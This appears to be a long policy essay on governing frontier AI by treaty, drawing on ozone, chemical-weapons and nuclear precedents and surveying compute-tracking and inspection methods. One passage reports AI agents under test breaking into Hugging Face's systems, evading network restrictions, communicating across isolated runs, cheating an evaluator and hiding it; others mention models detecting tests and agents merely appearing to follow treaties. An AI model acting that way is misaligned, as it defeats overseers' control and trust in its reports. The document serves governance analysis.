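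In 1991 the panel on substitutes reported that industrialised countries could stop using almost all the listed chemicals between 1995 and 1997. The following year the parties brought the deadline for CFCs forward from 2000 to 1996. The panel had shown that industry could meet an earlier date, but other evidence also influenced their decision. In February 1992 NASA announced that it had measured record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the northern hemisphere, and about a week later President George H. W. Bush promised to end American CFC production by the end of 1995.

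The panels have also warned about chemicals the treaty did not yet cover. An assessment in June 1992 examined the damage done by the pesticide methyl bromide, and the parties added it to the treaty that November.

Many of the experts on substitutes worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. This was an obvious conflict of interest, but excluding them would have deprived the panel of people who knew which replacements worked and how soon factories could switch.

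### What the chemical weapons board could not see

The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts. The board advises the director-general, who passes the advice on to member states. The board cannot require governments to give it information.

In its report for the 2013 review conference, the board mentioned the Novichok nerve agents, which a former Soviet scientist had described in print. It said it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. Western governments that knew more had kept quiet, and the parties listed Novichoks only after the Salisbury attack.

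The ozone panels had an easier job than a panel on frontier AI would have. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere, and companies with a good substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical want customers to know about it. Evidence about frontier AI is closer to evidence about nerve agents, because much of what matters belongs to organisations with reasons to keep it secret.

### The UN panel on AI

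In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from the same country or employer. They are to synthesise existing research in an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and can add shorter briefs when they think it necessary.

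The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia and China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Inquirer quoted the American delegate as saying that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. This is a strange objection to a panel that is not allowed to recommend policy, and it suggests that Washington would also oppose a body with real powers.

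In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report that describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. They also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so even complete results might be misleading.

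An annual report also goes out of date quickly. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it grows eightfold from one report to the next. The briefs are meant to cover developments between reports. The first appeared on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes AI agents that got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody directed the individual steps. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system and not just in a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intend,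 the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but did not recommend any.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure of the model and neglects the company's liability. This criticism is partly unfair, since the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gives overlooked "basic cybersecurity practices" as the immediate lesson. But whether the main cause was the company's security or the model's training matters for a treaty. National courts and regulators already have many of the tools they need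 to deal with careless security. But if current training methods produce agents with goals of their own, as the panel fears, even a well-run company could have the same problem, and someone has to find better methods.

The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. It has no power to demand records from companies that don't disclose them. It presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of up to two days a year. Unlike the ozone panels, it has no treaty to inform, so the meeting has no binding rules to change.

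### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American government asked a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out how to control atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, influenced their thinking the most. The consultants finished their work in March.

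The Acheson–Lilienthal Report started from the fact that a bomb and a power station need the same materials and much of the same processing. If every country ran its own uranium plants under international inspection, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was secretly supplying a weapons programme, and countries would still be rivals within the industry. The inspectors would also fall behind because, as the Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the report, people who only policed the technology would not know enough to recognise new threats.

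The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as making radioactive isotopes for medicine, under licence. A national plant for separating uranium would then be illegal whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

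In this plan, research would keep the Authority's knowledge up to date, so that the Authority could move the boundary between safe and dangerous work as the science changed. Research would also help with recruitment, because the consultants doubted that good scientists would want a career in policing.

The consultants had suggested that plants could "denature" uranium and plutonium, making them hard to use in bombs, and that countries could then safely run reactors on the denatured material. Within weeks the State Department had to issue a more cautious statement. Plutonium in particular proved very hard to denature, and in 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made from a lower grade of it. Inspectors working from a fixed 1946 list of safe activities would have allowed some dangerous ones.

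### What Baruch changed and why the talks failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN on 14 June 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on openness, and on the warning other countries would get if one country seized a plant. Baruch kept the Authority but added swift penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto.

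The Soviet Union was regularly outvoted at the UN, so the veto was its main protection there. Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with first a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroying existing bombs within three months, and then talks on control. According to a recent essay, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, Moscow saw the offer as intrusive inspection in return for a "pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm later.

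The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval meant little without Soviet agreement. Talks dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied these negotiations for lessons about other powerful technologies. They conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical." Truman's support fits this description fairly well. He let Baruch offer international control, but in July 1946 told him that the United States should keep its bombs until it was certain nobody else could make any. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and there is little sign that he would have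 stopped it in exchange for a promise.

Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that secrecy was important. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's good uranium ore. Few officials were allowed to see the figures behind his estimate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. A break-even calculation in Canfil's terms implies that a government expecting a 20-year lead will keep its weapon, while one expecting a four-year lead may well prefer a ban.

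Some obstacles were specific to 1946. The United States already had the bomb and had used it, so under the plan it would have had to give up an existing arsenal, while the Soviet Union would have had to agree not to build one. The Soviet Union was almost closed to foreigners, and there were no satellites to photograph its factories. The wartime alliance was breaking up over Iran and eastern Europe, and a Soviet spy ring in Canada had just been exposed.

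Governments in that period also had advantages that they lack with AI. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation from BlueDot Impact, notes that people had seen atomic bombs destroy cities before governments tried to control the weapons, and that future technologies may come with no such demonstration. Governments also owned the atomic industry in 1946, whereas an AI authority would have to take work away from some of the world's most valuable companies.

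Any negotiation of this kind would involve disputes over who gives up what first and whether a great power can veto its own punishment.

### A joint project and an inspection agency for AI

The closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority is the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Member states would run one highly secure laboratory, ban the most advanced AI development everywhere else, and share the benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that in a related plan by Miotti and Akash Wasil, only MAGIC could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model.

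The same review describes a rival design by Tolga Bilge, in which a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over training at 10^23 FLOP and study how to make AI safe. Nobody, including the laboratory, could train a model above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This cap addresses an awkward feature of MAGIC, which would try to build the same dangerous technology it forbids to everyone else.

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed something less drastic, writing that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Companies would keep building frontier models, but an international body could inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards, and restrict how they were used. A group of national leaders called for a similar body in September 2026, which The Tribune's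 *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* also compares to the IAEA.

The IAEA was founded in 1957, after the Baruch Plan had failed. It inspects plants that countries own, an arrangement Lilienthal's consultants thought would not work. That system has worked better than they feared, partly because the physics of bombs has changed so little. Since the 1970s, the agency's inspectors have treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and they don't need to design bombs to know what to look for.

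An AI agency would have no such constant, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The argument that inspectors must do research to stay competent is therefore much stronger for AI than it turned out to be for uranium.

### Pay, computing power and secrecy

Pay is the most obvious problem for either body. The UN bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, and a senior official earns roughly $200,000 a year. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher about $250 million over four years, or around 300 times as much a year. That was an extreme case, but ordinary packages at the leading companies are also several times what the UN pays. Some people would accept less money to work on safety, as staff at national AI institutes already do, but an agency would probably still lose many of its best people just as they became useful.

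MAGIC's ban would help here, because researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced models could do so only at the joint laboratory. It would also reduce the cost of computing. Suppose a joint laboratory had to match companies that were free to train with 10^27 FLOP. Training for 100 days would take about 234,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips would cost $7.3 billion, around 15 times the IAEA's regular annual budget, before buildings and electricity. If a treaty held everyone else to 10^24 FLOP, the laboratory could train with a hundred times the legal limit on about 23,000 chips, for $730 million. A group of rich countries could afford either sum, but in the first case they would have to spend more every year to keep up with the companies.

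Getting chips for a joint project would be harder than paying for them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. A project without either country would have access to little computing power, and the American government would have to let the project buy or take over hardware that American companies want.

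Secrecy is a bigger problem for the inspection agency than for MAGIC. MAGIC would know its own methods, but an agency would have to learn about methods that companies hide from each other, and its inspectors might later work for a competitor. A company could show inspectors a finished model without disclosing the technique that reduced the compute needed to train it, although that technique may be what makes the compute threshold obsolete. The agency would therefore need a right to see research results as well as models. MAGIC would still face secrecy from governments outside the treaty, since it could not easily tell whether one of them had found such a technique.

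### One laboratory, one target

The UN panel's report warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could lead to authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability. A single international laboratory would concentrate AI further. Supporters can reply that many governments would oversee the laboratory, and that without competitors it would have less reason to rush. But whoever gained control of the laboratory would face no rival with comparable AI, and a mistake there could affect everyone at once.

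Lilienthal's consultants considered a similar danger and wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have their own. That works for uranium because a seized factory is conspicuous and missing plutonium leaves a gap in the stock. But an AI model is a file, so a host government or a spy on the staff could copy it and leave the original in place. The other members might learn of the theft only when someone used the copy. Spreading data centres across several countries would protect the members' access to computing power, but storing the model at more sites would create more opportunities to steal it.

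Research findings can leak too. If MAGIC discovered how to train a powerful model with a tenth of the compute and the method leaked, the 10^24 cap that its monopoly depends on would protect much less.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would divide power among a council that makes political decisions, a commission that gives scientific advice, an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance, a laboratory that does the research, and a mechanism that settles disputes. This is safer than the Atomic Development Authority, which would have set the rules, issued the licences and run the plants. However, the agency could know less than the laboratory it is supposed to check, which is the problem the consultants had tried to solve by giving both jobs to one body.

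A smaller step would be to give a scientific panel a legal right to work inside AI companies. METR's stay at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal this way without training a frontier model. The panel would not need billions of dollars in chips, and governments would not have to nationalise the companies. But Anthropic invited METR in and removed much of the most useful evidence before the public saw it. A treaty would have to settle in advance what the panel could report to governments and whether a company could block those reports.

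## Verifying compliance as the technology changes

Verification is how a treaty's parties check that others comply. It has to cover undisclosed data centres as well as AI companies, because experts inside a company can report only on what they find there. What inspectors look for depends on whether the treaty limits compute or capability.

### What inspectors would have to check

Under a compute limit, inspectors mostly check physical things. Scher and colleagues propose that they locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and monitor what all of them are doing. Their proposed agreement would also restrict research, which is harder to check because a new algorithm takes up no space and draws no power. They would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations of the research restrictions.

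Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight such proposals by purpose. They found that the proposals emphasize stopping violations at monitored facilities more than tracking new chips or finding undeclared facilities.

To verify a capability limit, inspectors need to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses, that neither side can steal the other's secrets during the test, and that the test measures the forbidden ability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the first two problems nearly solved in theory. To address the first, a secured area of a chip can compute a short fingerprint of a model's code and numerical values and sign it with a secret key. If the fingerprint from the test matches the one from the model in use, the two models are the same.

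The chips are the weak point. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect secrets from a determined government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the main limitation is scale, because current versions of the secured area do not work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands. The third problem would remain even with better hardware, because a perfectly secure test can measure the wrong thing.

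Scher and Thiergart suggest a cross-check that needs no access to the model. A country with far more capable AI than it admits would probably use it, and the effects might show in its economy. These effects would be much harder to see if the country used the AI only for cyber operations or further AI research.

### How ready the methods are

The table gives two sets of ratings for the main methods. Scher and Thiergart judged how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop, assuming strong political support. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no new science.

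| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High, under a year | Near-term |
| Locating chips by signal timing | High, 2–4 years | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant versions |
| Inspectors counting chips | High, under a year | Deployable now |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | High, under a year | Near-term for limits on cluster size; speculative if built into chips |
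| Re-running parts of declared training | Medium, 1–5 years | Research needed |
| Secure processor in or beside each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Research needed |
| Whistleblower programmes | High, under a year | Not rated |

The verification methods that are ready now mostly require people to enter buildings or talk to staff, while the less intrusive ones need years of work. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because greater access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, a government that needed a treaty quickly could let inspectors read its developers' code, but it would have to want the treaty strongly to accept that much access.

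### Tracking and counting chips

New chips are easier to register than existing ones because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Nobody kept a central record of existing chips as companies sold them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch had also identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites.

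Servers at known locations can help verify where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost under a million dollars over several years. The method works only if each chip's key stays secret, and it is unclear whether current chips can ensure that.

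Inspectors can start without any of this. They would visit declared data centres, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras, and guards would watch the exits. The START treaty gave American and Soviet inspectors similar rights at the gates of missile factories.

Random checks work well when many chips are missing. If 5% are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Inspectors therefore need larger samples as algorithms improve and smaller numbers of missing chips become a concern.

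### Monitoring what the chips do

Electricity use and heat can show that a large facility is running, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would give a false alarm. Software that analyses several signals at once has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to mislead it.

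Even 95% accuracy would produce many false accusations. Suppose ten of 1,000 facilities are breaking the rules, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the violators and 95% of the compliant sites. It would flag nine or ten violators and about 50 compliant sites, so roughly five in six accusations would be wrong. Inspectors could use such a result to decide where to look, but a government could hardly impose sanctions based on it.

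Limits on data links avoid some of this guesswork. Large training runs connect thousands of chips at high speed, whereas a finished model can answer questions on a few dozen or a few hundred. Operators could therefore divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. Inspectors would check the networking equipment without needing to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the best options if governments need verification soon, though the limits could hamper permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

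Another approach is to check an operator's records. The operator logs each training run in enough detail for someone to repeat parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the run probably happened as described. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses instead on the link between a data centre and the outside world, where monitors could watch a whole cluster without fitting a device to every chip.

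Records have to be extremely complete if the compute cap is low. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed performs about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year. A training run at MIRI's cap would use 0.06% of that. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the site's work, the remaining 1% would still be enough for 15 such runs. Honest records can also be off by more than 1%, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Inspectors can more easily rule out a whole group of chips, for instance because its outside connection is too slow, than account for every operation.

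### Functions built into chips

A chip that could report or limit its own use would reduce the need for inspectors. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance of computation, and the chip stops working unless a regulator renews the allowances. Ansari calculates that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design seals the AI chip and a separate secure processor in a box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Engineers could fit some versions of the box to existing chips, and Scher and Thiergart think this would take two or three years, including mass production.

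New chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough were in use. Chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies for the five and a half to eight years this would take in total.

Both governments would also have to trust the design. China would want to know that an American company had not hidden a weakness in the chip, and many countries would refuse to let foreigners switch off their computers. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not need to be tamper-proof, so long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. Their seals do not stop anyone from moving uranium, but inspectors can see when a seal has been broken.

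### Whistleblowers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement. A treaty could offer people who report violations a secure channel and asylum abroad. Whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor can, such as a forbidden line of research. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

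Suppose each person who knows about a secret violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 95% if 300 people know and 26% if 30 do. People influence each other and fear the same police, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a larger group would still be more likely to produce a report. If AI takes over more of the research at AI companies, as METR found at Anthropic, fewer people will know enough to report anything. Insider reporting is the easiest method to start now, and it involves no technology that could go out of date, but it may still become less useful.

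### When less compute is enough

Algorithmic progress affects some verification methods more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared facilities to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A register of new chips is less affected, since it tracks each chip from the factory regardless of the compute threshold. Monitoring inside known facilities also continues to work, but it costs more as more facilities need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles, which might cause problems sooner.

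Inspectors would like to ignore small data centres, but developers can spread training over many sites, so the size of one site is a poor guide to the size of the training run. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numerical values adjusted during training) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but Scher and Thiergart think a treaty might still have to cover sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings. Progress in distributed training could also eventually make the limits on data links less effective.

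Starting a chip register early would make it easier to find unregistered chips, but would not remove the problem. Suppose governments start one today and miss some existing chips, but keep track of all new ones. The missing chips would become a smaller share of the world's total each year. However, if algorithmic efficiency triples annually, after three years they could do what would take 27 times as much compute today, although wear would offset some of that gain. If governments started the register three years later, they would have far more chips to look for, and each would be more useful to whoever had kept it.

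### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have already had to rebuild their system after it failed. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found it in order.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider access, and inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working secretly on a bomb for years. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors had not visited. Iraq had enriched uranium partly by a method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned.

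The inspectors had done what governments asked, which was to check that declared material stayed where it should be. The agency had a legal right to ask for special inspections elsewhere but had never used it to look for an undeclared site, partly because it had no evidence of one. The enrichment method was almost 50 years old, so new technology did not cause the failure.

On 15 May 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, some research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of nuclear work. The state can still shield commercial secrets during a visit, provided the inspectors can answer their question another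 way.

The protocol also has a fast procedure for keeping up with technology. The board, advised by a group of experts, can change the lists of activities and equipment that states must report on. Changes take effect after four months and don't need to be ratified by any parliament.

The protocol binds only states that accept it. About 40 had brought it into force by the end of 2003, and a little over 140 by 2025. Brazil, which enriches uranium, had still not signed. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, but stopped in February 2021, when inspectors had the most reason to want it.

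An AI treaty that allowed visits only to declared data centres would repeat the arrangement that failed in Iraq. Widening access later would mean asking each country again, and the states of most concern could refuse. The discovery in Iraq was also lucky, because inspectors got into the other buildings as a result of Iraq losing a war.

### Three inspections or seven

Disagreement over how much access inspectors should have can prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, while the United States asked for seven, down from about 20. The two countries had other disagreements, but they never settled this one, and the treaty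 they signed that August left underground tests legal.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a scientist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. A made-up example shows why science could not settle that question. Suppose there are 70 unclear tremors in a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 37% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 68% chance. Seven is clearly better, but the calculation cannot show whether 68% is enough.

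Daley expects similar arguments about AI. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Opponents could present any remaining gap as proof that the treaty can't be verified. Some of these gaps would be real. In the test-ban debate, too, explosions could be muffled, but experts disagreed about how well, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

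Daley suggests that countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of seismologists and other experts did this for two decades, and its work contributed to the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, countries would have to test much faster and repeat the tests as the technology changed.

### Transparency and security

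The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain more generally why governments resist inspections. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a war. An agreement is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing more than the other can safely show. Sometimes they can't, and the two may fail to agree even though both want the limit.

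AI facilities hold a lot of information that would be useful to a rival. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the military. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can put computing power to military use, or how a leading company organises its work.

Better analysis does not necessarily make verification easier. Suppose new AI tools let inspectors reach the same confidence with half the data, but also let them learn three times as much about unrelated matters from each record. The inspected country would then reveal 50% more unrelated information than before. It might respond by restricting access, which would make the other side more suspicious and lead its politicians to demand stronger checks. Daley proposes what he calls filterability, in which a system reveals whether the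 inspected party is complying and lets that party confirm what other information was released. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined two features of a technology that affect arms control: how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely it is integrated into the armed forces and the rest of the economy. Arms control is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then need deep access to sites that hold unrelated secrets. A missile silo is conspicuous and has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, often in a factory with trade secrets to protect. Daley adds that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks an inspection system partly for political reasons, such as disputes over export controls.

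He places AI computing between these two cases, and where it falls seems to depend on the rule being verified. AI chips are specialised and come from a few factories, so registering them is closer to counting missiles. A limit on training runs is harder to verify, since permitted and forbidden runs use the same machines. A ban on certain military uses of a general-purpose model would be at least as hard to verify as a ban on germ weapons, because the civilian and military versions could be copies of the same file.

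### Whether partial verification is enough

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called talks with China worthwhile but expected the results to be "a little bit limited", since the two countries still have to protect themselves from each other (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a stronger objection, that the United States could not tell whether China had slowed its AI development and so would have to race.

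One reply is that imperfect methods can support each other. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security functions in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, the six together would catch it 95% of the time. The last three, which need little new technology, would catch it 78% of the time. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers may also be less independent than they look, because a smaller secret project would be harder to detect by any of these methods.

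Another reply is that some rules need less certainty than others. The more a state would gain by cheating, the higher the detection rate needed to deter it, as with a developer that hides test results. If the gain is 19 times the loss from getting caught, the rate has to be above 95%. A state gains very little by reporting an AI incident late, so modest checks may be enough. A secret training run that produced superintelligence could be worth almost any penalty, and afterwards nobody might be able to impose one, so the sceptics' objection is strongest for rules against such runs.

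Timing matters as well as certainty. Daley imagines a treaty that requires only advance notice of large training runs. Inspectors would have to detect an important violation while the other side still had time to respond, which is a lower standard than proving that nobody is cheating. If they discovered the violation only after the developer had finished and copied the model, the notice requirement would have been useless.

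### AI that refuses to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building part of the enforcement into the AI. States would deploy agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If a government told such an agent to attack another country's power grid and the treaty forbade it, the agent would refuse. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and the proposal extends that practice to treaties.

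This approach is attractive because states would not have to monitor each other's instructions, which might include military plans. According to the paper, such agents would probably also help with promises that are hard to enforce later, such as sharing the benefits of AI, and with governments that look for loopholes. The paper focuses on agents that states deploy and on treaties written for the purpose, though it suggests the approach could later cover the laws of war or export controls.

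Before relying on this, another government would have to verify that the developer trained the agent to follow the treaty and not merely to appear to. It would also have to verify that the agent follows the treaty in situations nobody tested, including when the agent can detect that it is not in a test. Finally, it would have to verify that the state is using the copy inspectors examined, with no later changes, and is not running other agents without the restriction.

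Fingerprints and secure chips could eventually deal with the question of copies, but behaviour is harder to guarantee. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current systems follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that doing the same for much more capable systems may be extremely difficult, like the general problem of making AI do what people intend. The last condition again requires a search for undeclared facilities, because one unrestricted agent on a hidden cluster would be enough to get around the treaty. A country therefore could not stop tracking chips just because its rival's official agents were well behaved.

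Somebody also has to decide what the treaty means. The paper considers having agents apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special body to settle disputes. If agents always followed the latest version of the treaty, a new rule could take effect everywhere within hours, far faster than any current treaty procedure allows. But whoever controlled the official text would then have some control over every government's agents, so inspectors would have to protect that text as carefully as the models.

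## Whether governments will bind themselves in advance

Even a well-designed treaty needs governments that will sign it, and for AI the signatures of the United States and China matter most.

### The commitment problem

Two states may fail to make a deal that both prefer to a race, because one of them may later become strong enough to break its promise and the other knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it gets worse the faster power can shift. James Fearon used it in 1995 to explain some wars, in which a declining state attacks because it can't trust a rising one to treat it well later.

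Suppose the leading state in AI offers the state behind it a share *s* of the benefits of superintelligence. The state behind thinks the leader will keep its word with probability *h* and otherwise give it nothing. If it expects a share *r* from continuing to race, it should accept only when

*h* > *r* / *s*.

With *s* at 40% and *r* at 25%, the other side has to be more than 62.5% sure that the leader will keep its promise. Raising the offer, *s*, to 50% lowers that threshold to 50%, but a larger promise also gives the leader more to gain by breaking it.

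The leading government also has a reason to delay if it expects its lead to grow, because it can get better terms later. If its lead is shrinking, it would rather sign now, as Canfil's theory predicts, but then its rival can expect better terms by waiting. A deal is therefore easiest when both governments expect the balance between them to stay roughly the same.

Nuclear arms control fits fairly well with the idea that governments are reluctant to limit a technology while they lead in it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the United States built up its stockpile in the 1940s and 1950s to keep its advantage, but had lost much of that advantage by the early 1960s. The treaties limiting missiles and missile defences came later. However, the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union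 when the two signed the partial test ban in 1963, so a lead doesn't rule out every agreement.

The United States and China both have reason to think that time favours them in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suspects that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. But Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A country that is confident in its lead can hold talks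 at little risk, but agreeing to a limit could end that lead.

The commitment problem is less severe for a limit on building superintelligence than for a promise to share its benefits, because as long as both states obey the limit, neither gains the power to ignore it. Each state still has to believe that the other is obeying, which depends on verification.

Promises also depend on who is in office. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office. A ratified treaty would be harder for his successor to drop than a personal understanding, but ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and a later president might still withdraw.

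### What governments don't know about their own companies

Private companies build frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz draw on a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to argue that companies weigh risks and rewards differently from governments and may undervalue the national interest.

A government can promise only what it can make its companies do. It may misjudge its own lead, since the companies know more than it does about their unreleased models. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before either government could warn the other of an AI accident, it would need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing these reports, and probably hire technical staff to share them.

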